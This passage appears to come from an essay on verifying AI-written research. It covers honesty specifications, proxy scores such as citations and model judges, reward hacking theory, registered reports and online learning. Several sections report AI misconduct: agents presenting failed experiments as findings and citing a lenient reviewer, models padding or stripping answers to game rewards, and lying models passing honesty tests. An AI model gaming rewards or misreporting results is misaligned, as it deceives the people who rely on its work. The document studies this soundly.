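Here A(M, x) is what the model's answer asserts, and B(M, x) is what the model believes about the matter.

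Much of this is easy to make precise. A trained model is a definite calculation, the training method is a program, and D can be a program that generates questions. If researchers also write A and B as programs, the statement has an exact meaning. It might be very hard to prove for a large model, but they could test it by sampling. If the model answered 3,000 random questions from D without a contradiction, they could be 95% confident that the true contradiction rate was below 0.001.

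The difficult choices are in the definitions:

- **Belief (B).** Suppose B is whatever the model replies when someone asks it directly. A model that always tells the same lie then never contradicts its "beliefs". Or suppose B is a program that looks for beliefs inside the model and returns a blank when it finds none. A model with unreadable beliefs then gets a perfect score, much as a default value let the zero matrix count as having an inverse.
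- **Assertion (A).** As in the earlier example of an honesty test, misleading truths pass if A covers only literal statements.
- **Questions (D).** A model that lies once in 10,000 questions easily passes, even if it saves its lies for the questions that matter most.
- **"Makes".** If the model was already honest, the training method didn't make it so. A result about one model also says little about the next model that developers train the same way.

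The choice of definition can change whether a claim is true, even when nobody disputes the data. Suppose a model counts as honest if at most 0.1% of its answers are dishonest. Out of 1,000 answers, 20 are false, but the model believes 19 of those. Another 30 are true but misleading. The rate of dishonesty is 2% if dishonesty means saying something false, 0.1% if it means contradicting one's beliefs, and 3.1% if it means lying or misleading. The model is therefore honest only under the definition based on belief.

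A proof or a sample can show whether a model meets a definition, but people have to decide whether the definition captures honesty. As with "polyhedron", they do this largely by considering awkward cases, such as the consistent liar. Experiments can show how a model behaves in these cases but not whether the behaviour should count as dishonest, so judging the definition is conceptual research in Carlsmith's terms.

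Researchers could try to prove that a model that meets the definition never misleads its users. Such a proof would connect McCarthy's two kinds of specification, but it would require a formal theory of what users believe and how they respond to answers. Reviewers would then have to judge whether that theory was right.

### Arguing about a short definition

Formalisation still helps reviewers a lot, because they can argue about a short definition instead of a long proof. The dispute over Erdős problem 124 was mainly about whether some lists of powers should start with 1. Within hours, Bloom had settled which version the AI had proved, and nobody had to search the proof for mistakes.

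A precise definition is also easier to attack. One matrix is enough to show that the translation about inverses is wrong, and anyone can check the counterexample. A consistent liar is a similar counterexample to the definition of honesty based on direct questions.

Trying to write a proof can expose a bad statement. Despite his criticism, Smith thought such attempts were very useful because they force people to spell out their assumptions and often uncover simple bugs. A surprisingly easy proof can also suggest a bad statement. In Nguyễn's discussion, Buzzard remarked on how short the solution to problem 124 was, and another participant thought it reasonable to guess that someone had written the problem down wrongly.

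How much reading this saves depends on what the short definition relies on. One line of Lean can use terms whose definitions fill many pages, and reviewers need to understand those too. For example, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, a famous open problem, is that two quantities are equal. Buzzard noted in 2025 that Lean's main library defined neither quantity, so anyone who wanted to state the conjecture in Lean would first have had to define both correctly.

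In the statement about honesty, B might be a neural network trained to detect a model's beliefs. The formula would represent it with a single letter, but it might have millions of parameters, and nobody could judge it by reading them. Reviewers would need separate evidence that it detects what the model believes, including when the model is trying to hide it.

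## Scores that stand in for importance and fruitfulness

Researchers who can't define importance can still use a proxy, a measurable score that they expect to correlate with it, such as a citation count or a trained model's rating. A proxy becomes a verification predicate once somebody sets a pass mark, such as "at least 50 citations within five years". The specification gap is then the set of papers that pass without being important, together with the important papers that fail.

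### Citations

Cit

ation counts are closer to fruitfulness than most proxies because they at least depend on later work. *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a paper's potential impact as the total number of citations it is expected to receive over all future years, and a good judge as one that can tell which of two papers has the greater impact.

A language model was trained on 720,341 pairs of papers to pick the more cited paper in each pair. Both papers came from the same field and period, and one had significantly more citations than the other. The model was given only titles, abstracts and publication dates. It picked correctly on 82.7% of new pairs, up from 69.7% before training, and on 83.1% of 904 pairs of papers published after the training period.

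This is good evidence that a model can forecast citations. However, the papers in the second test came out in 2025 and had little time to collect citations, so the test measured early attention. A paper like Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen's, whose citations rose sharply only after decades, could easily have lost its comparison. An abstract also doesn't show whether a result is true. An exciting false claim may attract more citations than a dull true one, and a paper that cites a result to refute it still adds to the count.

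Tong and colleagues then used the judge to train a second model to propose research ideas. That model writes several ideas, the judge compares every pair, and each idea earns a reward equal to the share of comparisons it wins. Nobody has cited these ideas, so the reward depends entirely on the judge's forecasts. The judge was trained on published papers, but it now assesses proposals from a model that is being trained to write ideas the judge rates highly.

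### Acceptance by a conference

An acceptance records one committee's decision, and another committee might well have rejected the paper. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, add that acceptances, awards and citations all reflect an idea's execution, writing, timing and authors as well as the idea itself. These measures also become available months or years after someone has to judge the idea.

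Acceptances are especially weak evidence about AI systems that write papers cheaply. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer can submit many papers and announce only the acceptances. One system it lists, AI Scientist-v2, had three papers reviewed for a conference workshop, and one scored above the acceptance threshold. Readers can interpret that result because they know there were three papers.

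Kirgis and colleagues ran a different test, using the central questions of two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but not yet public. One paper was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting changes in the data given to a certain kind of model. For each question, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power to produce a paper. One of the original paper's authors then graded the agent's version as a conference reviewer would.

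The reviewers gave the two papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, run hundreds of experiments, and started from hypotheses much like the original authors'. But they dropped their most ambitious ideas after small, weak tests and presented the failures as substantive findings. One reviewer objected that the agent had tried a few signals without success and concluded that no useful signal existed.

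The agents also had access to AI reviewers. Their own reviewing tool never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds of revision, and it identified many of the faults that the human experts later found. But it mixed the serious faults with minor ones, and the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. A more lenient outside tool recommended accepting early drafts, and both agents cited that verdict in their final reports. If an author can choose among several reviewers, getting a paper accepted by at least one of them is much easier than getting it accepted by a particular one.

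It is hard to tell how good the stricter AI reviewer was, because both papers were bad and a program that rejected everything would have agreed with the experts just as well. The experts also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have favoured their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues repeated one experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol and saw nearly all the same failures. But two research questions are a small sample, and both companies have since released stronger models.

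### Resemblance to what researchers did next

Another proxy for a good idea is whether researchers later publish something like it. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025, asked them for proposals, and compared more than 90,000 proposals with papers that researchers in those areas published in 2026.

One score measures how much the proposals' citations overlap with those of the papers. The other compares ideas. A language model summarises each document's problem, motivation, approach, research plan and type of contribution, and a second model checks which of these match, with rare matches counting for more. Even papers from the same field seldom share an approach, so Zhong and colleagues also scored the 2026 papers against one another to set a human baseline. On average, the agents reached about 26% of this baseline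 for citations and 18% for ideas. Their proposals matched the papers on problem and motivation much more often than on approach or plan.

A low score could mean that the agents had poor ideas or that they had good ideas nobody had pursued. Zhong and colleagues therefore asked eleven reviewers to assess 96 proposals and 96 papers from 2026 without telling them which were which. On a scale from 0 to 100, reviewers gave the papers 71 for expected success and the proposals 50. The gap was 15 points for proposals that matched a paper and 26 points for those that didn't, so Zhong and colleagues concluded that the unmatched proposals were weaker directions, not overlooked opportunities.

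That may be true on average, but the reviewers predicted success without seeing outcomes, and predictions are probably least reliable for unusual ideas. The reviewers also labelled 86% of the proposals as AI-written, compared with 39% of the papers, so they may often have recognised the source. Across models, resemblance was a poor guide to quality. Llama 4 Scout, the oldest of the six models, matched more human ideas than any other and received the lowest ratings.

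In *Priced Guidance*, Wen, Ma and Liang (2026) measure how much help a model needs to reach the main idea of a particular recent paper. The model writes multiple-choice questions and assigns each answer a probability. A guide who knows the paper picks the answer, and an answer with probability p counts as −log₂ p bits of help, so one with probability 1/8 counts as three bits. If the total is K bits, the model had a probability of at least 2⁻ᴷ of reaching the idea without help.

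For 87 papers, the best single model, Claude Fable 5.1, had a median score of 69.9 bits. This guarantees only about a one in 10²¹ chance of finding such an idea unaided. But Wen and colleagues warn against taking a high score as a sign of poor ideas. There are so many possible good papers that even a researcher who writes one would have been very unlikely to write any other particular one.

### Forecasts of experiments

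Forecasts have a clear advantage over opinions about importance, because an experiment eventually shows whether they were right. In *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation*, Mule, Garikaparthi and Patwardhan (2026) trained models to predict which of two ideas would score better on a given benchmark. Which idea scored better is an exact predicate, and public leaderboards supplied the answers for 11,488 pairs.

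After training, a small model with 8 billion parameters got 77.1% of the test pairs right, compared with 61.1% for GPT-5. A pair counted as right only if the model gave the correct answer with the two ideas presented in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%. Nearly all the training was on language tasks. On benchmarks from other fields, the small model's accuracy fell to 45.7%, about the same as GPT-5's on those benchmarks.

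Even a perfect forecaster of this kind would be of little help in judging importance. It could predict which of two methods will win on a benchmark, but not whether the benchmark matters. It would also rank an idea that fails in an instructive way below a small tweak that gains half a point. Mule and colleagues suggest using their model to shortlist ideas, but they have not yet measured how well that works.

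In Kanke (2026), *rTaste*, the agents also had to choose the question. Working alone or in teams, six AI models read seven recent papers on language processing and proposed five small experiments each time. An agent set a threshold for each experiment's result, estimated the probability of reaching it, and ranked the five experiments by how worthwhile they were. Other agents then attempted all 415 experiments, including those ranked last, and three AI auditors assessed the results.

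The auditing process classed 194 of the 415 experiments as sound, valuable and new. Of these, 73 also went beyond the original paper in a non-obvious way. The agents were quite good at producing worthwhile experiments, but there was little evidence that they could identify the best ones. An agent's first choice was the auditors' favourite in 38% of cases, compared with 20% for a random choice. This was only 3 percentage points better than choosing the experiment the agent had written down first (95% confidence interval −8 to 15).

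The agents' forecasts had some value. Kanke scored them by the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, so a perfect forecaster would score 0. The agents scored 0.192, while a forecast based only on how often experiments on the other papers reached their thresholds scored 0.240. A fresh copy of the same model, which saw only the paper and the five proposals, forecast about as well as the agent that had designed them.

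Whether a test passes can depend more on its threshold than on its finding. Four agents tested whether a model's own errors do more harm than random errors of the same size, and the AI reviewers read all four results as supporting that claim. Three agents had set the threshold at a difference of 5 percentage points and passed, while the fourth had set it at 8 and failed. An agent rewarded for passing can therefore choose easy thresholds, and one rewarded for accurate forecasts can choose experiments with obvious results. Kanke's measure of value avoids both problems, but it comes from AI auditors and would itself need to be tested against people's judgement or later outcomes.

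### Rubrics and model judges

A rubric breaks a judgement into a list of requirements. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) had a language model extract a research goal from each published paper, along with ten things a good plan for that goal should include. They then trained another model to write plans. A copy of that model from before the training graded each plan, and the reward was the share of rubric items the plan satisfied, minus a penalty if the plan was too long.

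Machine-learning experts spent 225 hours comparing plans for 100 goals. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of comparisons, but thought its plans were less feasible and slightly less clear about what to do. They also judged 84% of the rubric items to be necessary for a good plan.

The rubric lists ten things a plan should include, all from a paper that took one route to the goal. An equally good plan that took a different route might miss several of them. The goal is given, so the rubric doesn't test whether it was worth pursuing. Goel and colleagues deliberately leave questions of novelty and value to the researchers who set the goals.

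A model judge can also give an overall verdict without a rubric, in which case the predicate is the judge's preference. Li and Chen tested such a judge on 26 early research ideas. For each idea, they took the version its authors later carried out, removed the results, and paired it with a language model's rewrite of the early idea. The model had produced the rewrite in one attempt, without searching the literature or running anything. The judge read only the two texts, once in each order.

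The judge preferred the authors' version in 13 pairs and the untested rewrite in 10. In the other three, its answer changed with the order in which the two were presented. It favoured the authors' version more clearly on novelty (19 pairs to 3), but rated the rewrite as more feasible in 16 pairs to 8. Nobody carried out the rewrites, so some may have been better ideas, but the judge's overall verdict in this study depended only weakly on whether anyone had developed the idea through real experiments.

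Li and Chen then let a judge search the literature before deciding which version was more novel, but this did not help. The judge preferred the original version in 13 pairs and the rewrite in 9. The search could find work similar to the original versions' specific claims, but several of the rewrites' claims were too vague to match anything. In an earlier pilot, a judge had also treated an idea's own citations as evidence that it was not novel. Training a system with such a judge would reward it for being vague and leaving out references.

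### How a search defeats a good average

Like reviewers' error rates, figures such as 77% and 83% are averages over a particular collection, and they may not hold for the candidates that a search selects. Suppose researchers have tested a score carefully and found that only 1% of the candidates that pass it are bad. If a search goes through several independent passing candidates, the chance that it meets at least one bad one rises quickly:

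| Passing candidates | Chance that at least one is bad |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% |
| 100 | 63.4% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% |

The last figure is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰.

The danger comes from picking a candidate for a reason connected with its badness, not from encountering a bad one. Suppose the good candidates score between 70 and 90, while the bad ones exploit a flaw in the grader and score 95. A search that takes the highest score will then choose a bad candidate in 99.996% of cases, whereas picking one of the 1,000 passing candidates at random would give a bad one only 1% of the time.

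The calculation assumes that candidates are bad independently. If they all come from one model with the same tendencies, the bad ones may be clustered, and many searches will find none. The problem then occurs in fewer searches, but a search that reaches a cluster may find mostly bad ones.

Making the score stricter requires a lot of checking. For the chance of meeting a bad candidate among 1,000 to stay below 1%, no more than about one passing candidate in 100,000 can be bad. To be 95% confident of that, researchers would have to check roughly 300,000 passing candidates and find no bad ones. They might manage this for computer programs with automatic tests, but they could not do it for fruitfulness, where a single check may take fifteen years.

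Training a model against a score is also a search, and Goel and colleagues found that their score became a less reliable measure of quality as training went on. The grader's scores kept rising throughout, but after about 120 steps the scores from a stronger model not used in training stopped keeping pace. Later plans contained superfluous details that may have inflated the grader's scores. The grader also rated the plans as increasingly efficient, while the stronger model rated them as less and less efficient. Goel and colleagues therefore used the version of their model from step 100.

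Mule and colleagues had a similar problem when they rewarded a model for correct predictions and for laying out its reasoning in the right format. The model stopped giving any reasoning but kept the format. When they added a penalty for short answers, it repeated three or four sentences until the answer was long enough.

### When a proxy reward can't be gamed

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when it is safe to train an AI on a proxy reward function instead of the true one. An AI's policy gives its probability of taking each action in each situation. The two reward functions are hackable if some change of policy raises the expected proxy reward and lowers the expected true reward.

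A proxy can be hackable even if it ranks every individual option correctly. Imagine an AI that can write three kinds of paper:

| Kind of paper | True value | Citations |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 4 | 6 |
| C | 0 | 0 |

A ranks first, B second and C third in both true value and citations. If the AI tosses a fair coin to choose between writing A and C, its work has an expected value of 5 and 5 expected citations. If it always writes B instead, its expected citations rise to 6 but the expected value of its work falls to 4. Every reversal of this kind is ruled out only if B's citation count lies exactly four tenths of the way from C's to A's, as its true value does.

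Skalse and colleagues proved a general version of this for environments with finitely many states and actions, where rewards depend only on the current state and action. They assumed that the set of available policies contains an open set, which roughly means that the AI can start from some policy and adjust its probabilities slightly in any direction. Under these conditions, a pair of reward functions is unhackable only if one of them gives every available policy the same value or both rank the policies in the same order.

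The result still holds if we consider only policies that nearly maximise the proxy, or only policies that leave very little to chance, because both sets contain an open set. It changes if the AI has a finite list of policies to choose from. As long as at least two of them behave differently, every true reward has some proxy that can't be gamed and is neither constant nor equivalent to that reward. In the example, citations are a safe proxy if the AI has to choose one kind of paper and write only that kind.

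Such proxies can be hard to recognise. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that can clean any combination of three equally important rooms. Rewarding it for cleaning the attic and the bedroom is safe, because no choice that earns more reward leaves the house less clean. Rewarding it for the attic alone is unsafe, because cleaning only the attic would then earn more than cleaning both other rooms. Telling the safe reward from the unsafe one requires knowing how much each room matters, and we lack the equivalent information for research.

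As Kuhn pointed out, sensible people weigh the criteria differently, so two people's ideas of true value may rank an AI's policies differently. Suppose they do, and neither person is indifferent between all the policies. If the policies include an open set, the theorem implies that no useful score can be unhackable for both people, because it would have to match two different rankings.

Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict". It counts a proxy as hackable even if training is very unlikely to find the harmful change, so a hackable proxy may work well in practice. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) uses a more forgiving definition. It requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward under some base policy, such as the AI's behaviour before training. Hacking then means that the policy that maximises the proxy earns less true reward than the base policy. This can happen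 because the correlation may disappear when the behaviour changes. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that, under its assumptions, its method of correcting a reward rules out hacking in this sense.

### The case for using scores anyway

Defenders of these scores can fairly reply that human judgement is a proxy too. Li and Chen cite a blind study in which experts agreed on only 56.1% of their rankings of research ideas, and reviewers don't have a strong record of predicting which accepted papers will be influential. Authors can also learn to please reviewers. If an AI is rewarded whenever a person approves its paper, that approval is a proxy reward, and the theorem applies to it as much as to a formula.

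If a score is tied to an outcome, people can find out when it is wrong. Tong and colleagues could test their judge on papers from a later year, and Mule and colleagues could test theirs on another group's data, where one version got 67.5% right. Goel and colleagues noticed the divergence in their training because they had a second grader. Senior researchers' judgment of what matters may be better than any of these scores, but hardly anyone records their predictions.

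To improve a score, researchers also need to know about the good ideas it rejects. Kanke could compare the agents' first choices with their last ones because the study ran every experiment. Most funders will never see what the projects they turned down would have produced, but they could learn something about it by using part of their budget to fund a random selection of those projects.

Such tests can make a citation forecast more accurate without making citations a better measure of importance. They also have to cover the candidates people will use. A developer who always takes the best of 1,000 ideas should check a sample of those winners, not of everything that passed. If 300 winners from separate searches are all good, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of winners from such searches are bad. This takes far fewer checks than testing the score on 300,000 ordinary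 candidates. But the result holds only for that model and search method, so a stronger model searching a million ideas would need a new test.

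## Which guarantees survive when the verifier must also define success

A verifier can choose a test for good research, such as a score, a formal statement or a panel's verdict, without knowing whether it is the right test. Soundness then applies only to the chosen test. Some weaker guarantees still apply to what people meant by good research, but each depends on an assumption that must come from outside the protocol.

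### The protocol's error and the gap

Let R be the chosen test, and call a piece of work bad if it falls short of what people meant by success. Suppose a protocol accepts work that fails R with probability at most δ. Bad work can get through in two ways. Either it fails R and slips past the protocol, or it passes R and the protocol has no reason to stop it. Therefore

Pr[accepted and bad] ≤ δ + Pr[passes R and bad].

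For example, suppose a journal receives 1,000 papers, 50 of them pass R but are bad, and δ is 1%. On average the journal accepts at most 60 bad papers: 50 from the specification gap and 10 from errors in the protocol. Reducing δ to one in a trillion would remove only the last 10. If the journal accepts 200 papers in total, up to 30% of them are bad.

No protocol for R can limit the 50. Two groups of readers could agree on what R is, yet one could value every paper that passes and the other none. The verifier would receive the same papers and ask the same questions whichever group is right, so it would accept the same papers. To protect the second group, it would have to reject nearly everything that passes R, and then it would no longer be complete. More rounds, more provers or better cryptography would not change this, because the argument does not depend on how the protocol works.

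The gap also depends on who submits the work. An AI system that searches for papers that pass R may find far more bad ones than human authors would write by accident. Experts can estimate the gap by judging a random sample of passing papers without using R, but the estimate is only as good as their verdicts and applies only to the kind of submission they sampled.

The inequality still helps people decide what to improve. In the experiment with textbook statements, Lean's error rate was close to zero, but at least 24% of one agent's translations compiled with the wrong meaning. A better way of comparing translations with the originals could therefore have helped much more than a better proof checker.

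### Tests that only reject

People who can't say what makes research good can often name something that disqualifies it. If every good paper meets some condition N, a verifier can reject every paper that fails N without losing a good one, even if nobody can define "good". The verifier can fix N in advance and enforce it against any author. Passing N doesn't show that a paper is good, since any number of bad papers may also pass.

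Consistency is the simplest such condition. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) applies it to AI models whose answers people cannot check directly, such as chess programs that play better than any human and models that forecast events. One pair of contradictory answers shows that the model is wrong somewhere, but proving that it never contradicts itself is usually hard. The judge in Li and Chen's study, for instance, changed its preference in three of 26 pairs when the texts appeared in the other order, so at least one verdict on each of those pairs must be wrong. A judge can pass this check and still be wrong, for example by always preferring the longer text.

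A consistency check can also help with definitions. People who disagree about the meaning of honesty may still agree that a model that always tells the same lie is dishonest. They could train such a model and reject any honesty test that gives it a good score. This would rule out tests that only compare a model's answers with one another. But it would not show that the remaining tests measure honesty, and it requires people to agree on the known cases first.

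Common features of good work can be mistaken for necessary ones. Copernicus's system conflicted with the accepted physics of its time, and Prout's idea conflicted with careful measurements of chlorine, so a rule that rejected every theory with such conflicts would have rejected both. Even replication (testing the same question with new data) is not strictly necessary, since a replication with a 90% chance of detecting a real effect will miss it one time in ten.

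A safer condition for a paper based on data is reproducibility, meaning that the same analysis of the same data gives the reported result. Center for Open Science's *Large-Scale Collaboration Releases New Findings on Research Credibility* (2026) summarises the results of SCORE, a programme in which 865 researchers examined published claims from the social and behavioural sciences. They tried to reproduce 143 papers and matched the reported results precisely for 54% of them and at least approximately for 74%. These figures were 77% and 91% when the original authors had shared both data and code, but 11% and 38% when the researchers had to rebuild the dataset from public sources.

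A failure to reproduce a result may therefore mean only that some information is missing. A journal can prevent this by requiring every author to submit data and code, which an AI system should be able to provide easily. If the code then gives a different number from the one in the paper, the paper has misreported its analysis, whether or not its conclusions are true.

Passing this test is weak evidence that a finding will replicate. In SCORE, 49% of 164 papers replicated, and effects in the new data were on average less than half as large as the originals. *Assessments of Credibility in the Social and Behavioral Sciences* reports pairwise correlations of 0.30, −0.04 and −0.23 between reproducibility, replicability and robustness (whether other reasonable analyses of the same data give a similar result). One of these correlations is probably inaccurate, because the researchers chose papers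 for robustness tests partly by whether they had reproduced. Economics had nearly the highest estimated rate of reproducibility (70%) and the lowest of replicability (43%), while education had the lowest rate of reproducibility (25%) and the highest of replicability (63%). These estimates are very uncertain, but they don't support using one test in place of another.

A paper could pass all three and still be poor research. The Center for Open Science's *Increasing Precision of Terms Related to Reproducibility and Replicability* points out that credibility also depends on valid methods and on claims that reflect how uncertain the evidence is. A result can also be reproducible, robust and replicable without being important.

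### Criteria fixed before the results

As the example of the two networks showed, a test means little if the verifier can adjust it after seeing the answer. *The past, present, and future of Registered Reports* (Chambers and Tzavella, 2022) describes how many scientific journals guard against this with registered reports. Researchers submit their question, hypotheses, methods and plan of analysis before doing the study. If reviewers approve, the journal promises to publish the paper whatever the results. After the study, reviewers check whether the researchers followed the plan and whether the evidence supports the conclusions, but they may not reopen the question or the methods.

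Preregistration protects the error rate of a statistical test. Suppose a hypothesis is false and a researcher tries 20 independent analyses, each with a 5% chance of wrongly supporting it. The chance that at least one wrongly supports it is 64%. If the researcher has to name one analysis in advance, the chance stays at 5%. This guarantee assumes that the researcher hasn't already seen the data and follows the registered plan.

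Results support the hypothesis much less often in registered reports than in ordinary papers. Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021), in *An Excess of Positive Results*, looked at the first hypothesis in each of 152 ordinary psychology papers and 71 registered reports. The results supported it in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. *Study preregistration* found a similar contrast in an early registry of studies, where 16% of the hypotheses registered in advance gave significant results, compared with 46.6% of the others.

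The research in registered reports also seems to be more careful. Chambers and Tzavella cite a study in which other researchers could reproduce the results of 57% of 35 registered reports, compared with 31% of ordinary articles in an earlier analysis. In another study they cite, 353 scientists rated papers in both formats. According to Center for Open Science's *Initial evidence that Registered Reports are associated with greater research rigor* (2021), registered reports did better on all 19 criteria. The differences in rigour were large, but those in novelty and creativity were too small to distinguish from chance.

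None of these comparisons assigned authors to a format at random. More careful researchers may choose registered reports, and authors who know that a journal will publish any result may test riskier hypotheses. The drop in positive results is so large that less selective reporting probably explains part of it, but nobody knows how much. *The Registered Revisions Project*, from the Center for Open Science, is recruiting journals for randomised experiments on a related format, which should give better evidence about that format.

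Journals differ in whether they assess the importance of a research question. Under TU Delft's *Registered Reports Guidelines*, editors do not base their decisions on how important, novel or clear the results seem. According to Chambers and Tzavella, *Cortex* and *Royal Society Open Science* ask whether the question is scientifically valid, not whether it is important. *PLOS Biology* and *Nature Human Behaviour* do assess the question's importance, but only before the study. This prevents an exciting result from influencing the reviewers, but they still have to judge importance without a rule. The *Journal of Consumer Research* (JCR, 2026) asks authors to show that their paper will be a worthwhile contribution however the results turn out, and warns that the Registered Reports format does not suit speculative questions.

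Fixing a plan also locks in its mistakes. Chambers and Tzavella tell reviewers who notice a flaw in the methods only after the study is done to mention it, but not to expect the editor to reject the paper. At the three journals where Chambers edited registered reports, no paper had failed at that stage. According to *Practical routes to preregistration*, authors can make only minor changes to an approved plan, and only if an editor agrees.

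For instance, a plan registered in 1750 to test Euler's formula on every solid with flat faces would have ended in a negative result, because the formula fails for a solid shaped like a picture frame. The plan could not have included a criterion for judging the better definition of "polyhedron" that mathematicians reached by studying such cases. Authors may report such ideas as unplanned exploration or register a new plan with the new definition, but the old plan can't be used to show that the new definition is better.

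People can apply the same discipline to AI-written research. *Trust, but verify, audit and attribute* (2026) proposes a procedure in which a person states the claims and the conditions for accepting them before an AI system runs, and specifies how to read any ambiguous phrase. The system may say "proved" only if it has a general proof or an exact certificate. If it has only tried some cases, it must say "checked on examples". Afterwards the person decides whether to accept the verdicts. This stops the system from quietly replacing a hard claim with an easier one, as long as the person stated the right claim.

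### Learning the test from mistakes

Perhaps the verifier can learn the right test from experience. Nick Littlestone analysed this problem in the 1980s as a game between a learner and an adversary. *Private PAC Learning May be Harder than Online Learning* (2024) gives the rules, which require the adversary to choose the right test before the first round.

Suppose a journal has a list of a million candidate tests, each of which reads a paper and votes to accept or reject it. One of them is always right, but the journal doesn't know which. It can use the halving algorithm:

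1. When a paper arrives, all the remaining candidates vote.
2. The journal follows the majority.
3. Somebody reveals the right verdict.
4. The journal deletes every candidate that voted the wrong way.

Whenever the journal makes a mistake, at least half of the remaining candidates voted for it, and these are eliminated. One mistake leaves at most 500,000 candidates and two leave at most 250,000. After 19 mistakes, at most one can remain, because 1,000,000/2¹⁹ is about 1.9. The right test never votes the wrong way, so it must be the one that remains, and the journal makes no more mistakes. The limit of 19 holds for any number of papers in any order.

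The number of mistakes grows very slowly with the length of the list, so even 10³⁰ candidates allow at most 99. The computation grows much faster because a simple version of the algorithm has to consult every remaining candidate about every paper, as *Efficient Algorithms for Learning Monophonic Halfspaces in Graphs* (2024) notes.

The limit also doesn't determine when the mistakes happen. A journal that has made only 12 may have seven more to come, so it cannot certify any particular paper. The guarantee also requires the right test to be on the list. Zhang and Chaudhuri (2016), in *The Extended Littlestone's Dimension for Learning with Mistakes and Abstentions*, studied the case where even the best candidate is wrong about, say, 50 cases. For some lists, a learner that asks for help only a finite number of times can then be forced into at least 50 mistakes. If people revise what they mean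 by success, as mathematicians did with "polyhedron", the journal may already have deleted the test that is now right.

#### Late or missing verdicts

Fruitfulness has a more obvious problem, which is that the right verdict arrives late. The journal that accepts 200 papers a year waits 15 years to learn whether each was fruitful. Suppose for simplicity that it receives only 200 a year and learns the same about the papers it rejects. It could run 3,000 copies of the halving algorithm in rotation, so that each copy gets its verdict before its next paper. Each copy makes at most 19 mistakes, so the limit is 57,000 in total. The journal would take 285 years to receive that many papers, and it could be wrong about every one of them without violating the guarantee.

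Joulani, György and Szepesvári (2013), in *Online Learning under Delayed Feedback*, found that delay multiplies a learner's losses in the worst case, when an adversary chooses the examples, but only adds to them when the examples come at random from a stable source. Papers by human authors may be closer to the random examples, while an AI system that adapts to the journal's decisions may be closer to the adversary.

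In reality, the journal would probably never learn about many of the papers it rejected. Learning theorists call this apple tasting, since someone who throws an apple away never finds out whether it was good. *Apple Tasting* (Raman, Subedi and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier method that compensates by randomly accepting some items it would otherwise reject. Combined with halving, it would make at most about 891 mistakes on average over 10,000 papers, instead of 19. With a finite list, a learner can eventually stop making mistakes even without feedback on rejected papers. For some infinite lists, Raman and colleagues proved that the number of mistakes must keep growing with the square root of the number of papers.

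*Fundamental Bounds on Online Strategic Classification* (2023) shows that authors can also defeat plain halving by adapting to the test. If each of the million candidates accepts good papers only in its own house style, then 999,999 candidates reject any given style, and so does the majority vote. A good author who would switch to any style the journal accepts has no reason to switch, and the journal wrongly rejects the paper. The journal can't delete any candidate, because each one, used alone, would have led the author to switch to its style and would then have accepted the paper, so the journal can repeat this mistake forever.

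#### One mistake too many

Nineteen mistakes may be a small price for a journal but not for a developer deciding whether to release AI systems that could kill large numbers of people. To avoid mistakes, the learner can say "don't know" and ask an expert. Zhang and Chaudhuri give earlier results on how often it may have to do so. For a million candidates, they work out as follows:

| Mistakes allowed | Limit on "don't know" answers |
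|---|---|
| 0 | 999,999 |
| 1 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 300 |
| 5 | 60 |

A learner that must make no mistakes has to ask whenever two remaining candidates disagree, and each answer may rule out only one candidate. Allowing one mistake reduces the limit by a factor of 500.

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, point out that most guarantees in learning theory assume the learner can recover from every mistake. They study a learner that can ask a mentor what to do. In general, the learner either has to keep asking at a steady rate forever or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor would always have avoided one.

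They also found that the learner can ask for advice less and less often and still become almost as safe as the mentor if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn and advice about one case is nearly as good for similar cases. These conditions seem reasonable for a robotic vehicle with a human driver, but they are more doubtful for conceptual research, where two papers can look almost identical even though one rests on a confused definition. The learner also does only about as well as its mentor, so somebody must already be able to make the decision safely.

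The standard comes from whatever reveals the mistakes. If later experiments reveal them, the journal learns which papers those experiments will support, but if a panel of senior researchers does, the journal learns to predict the panel's judgments, including any errors its members share.

### Reviewers who make slips

Even when a claim is definitely true or false, a person who checks it may make mistakes. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, modelled a person who questions an AI system about a claim and checks the details of its answers. In this model, the truth is fixed independently of the person's judgement, which can be wrong, whereas in the oracle protocols human judgements define the correct answer.

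The main example is a conference schedule that an AI system claims has no conflicts. In a simplified version, the schedule must meet 100 requirements, such as never putting a speaker in two places at once, and it breaks one. The organiser checks requirements at random and rejects the schedule at the first failure. Each check has a 1% chance of landing on the broken requirement, so the chance that n checks all miss it is 0.99ⁿ. The organiser needs 459 checks for a 99% chance of finding the flaw.

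Now suppose the schedule has no conflicts, but on each check the organiser has a 1% chance of misreading a time and seeing a conflict that isn't there. The chance of making no such mistake in 459 checks is 0.99⁴⁵⁹, or about 1%. So the procedure rejects about 99% of good schedules, although it also catches 99% of bad ones. For 99% of good schedules to pass, the organiser could make this mistake only about once in 46,000 checks.

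The trouble is that each check reveals so little. Stronger checks need fewer repetitions and leave less room for slips:

| Chance that one check exposes a flaw | Checks for 99% detection | Chance that a true claim survives 1% slips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 7 | 93% |
| 1 in 10 | 44 | 64% |
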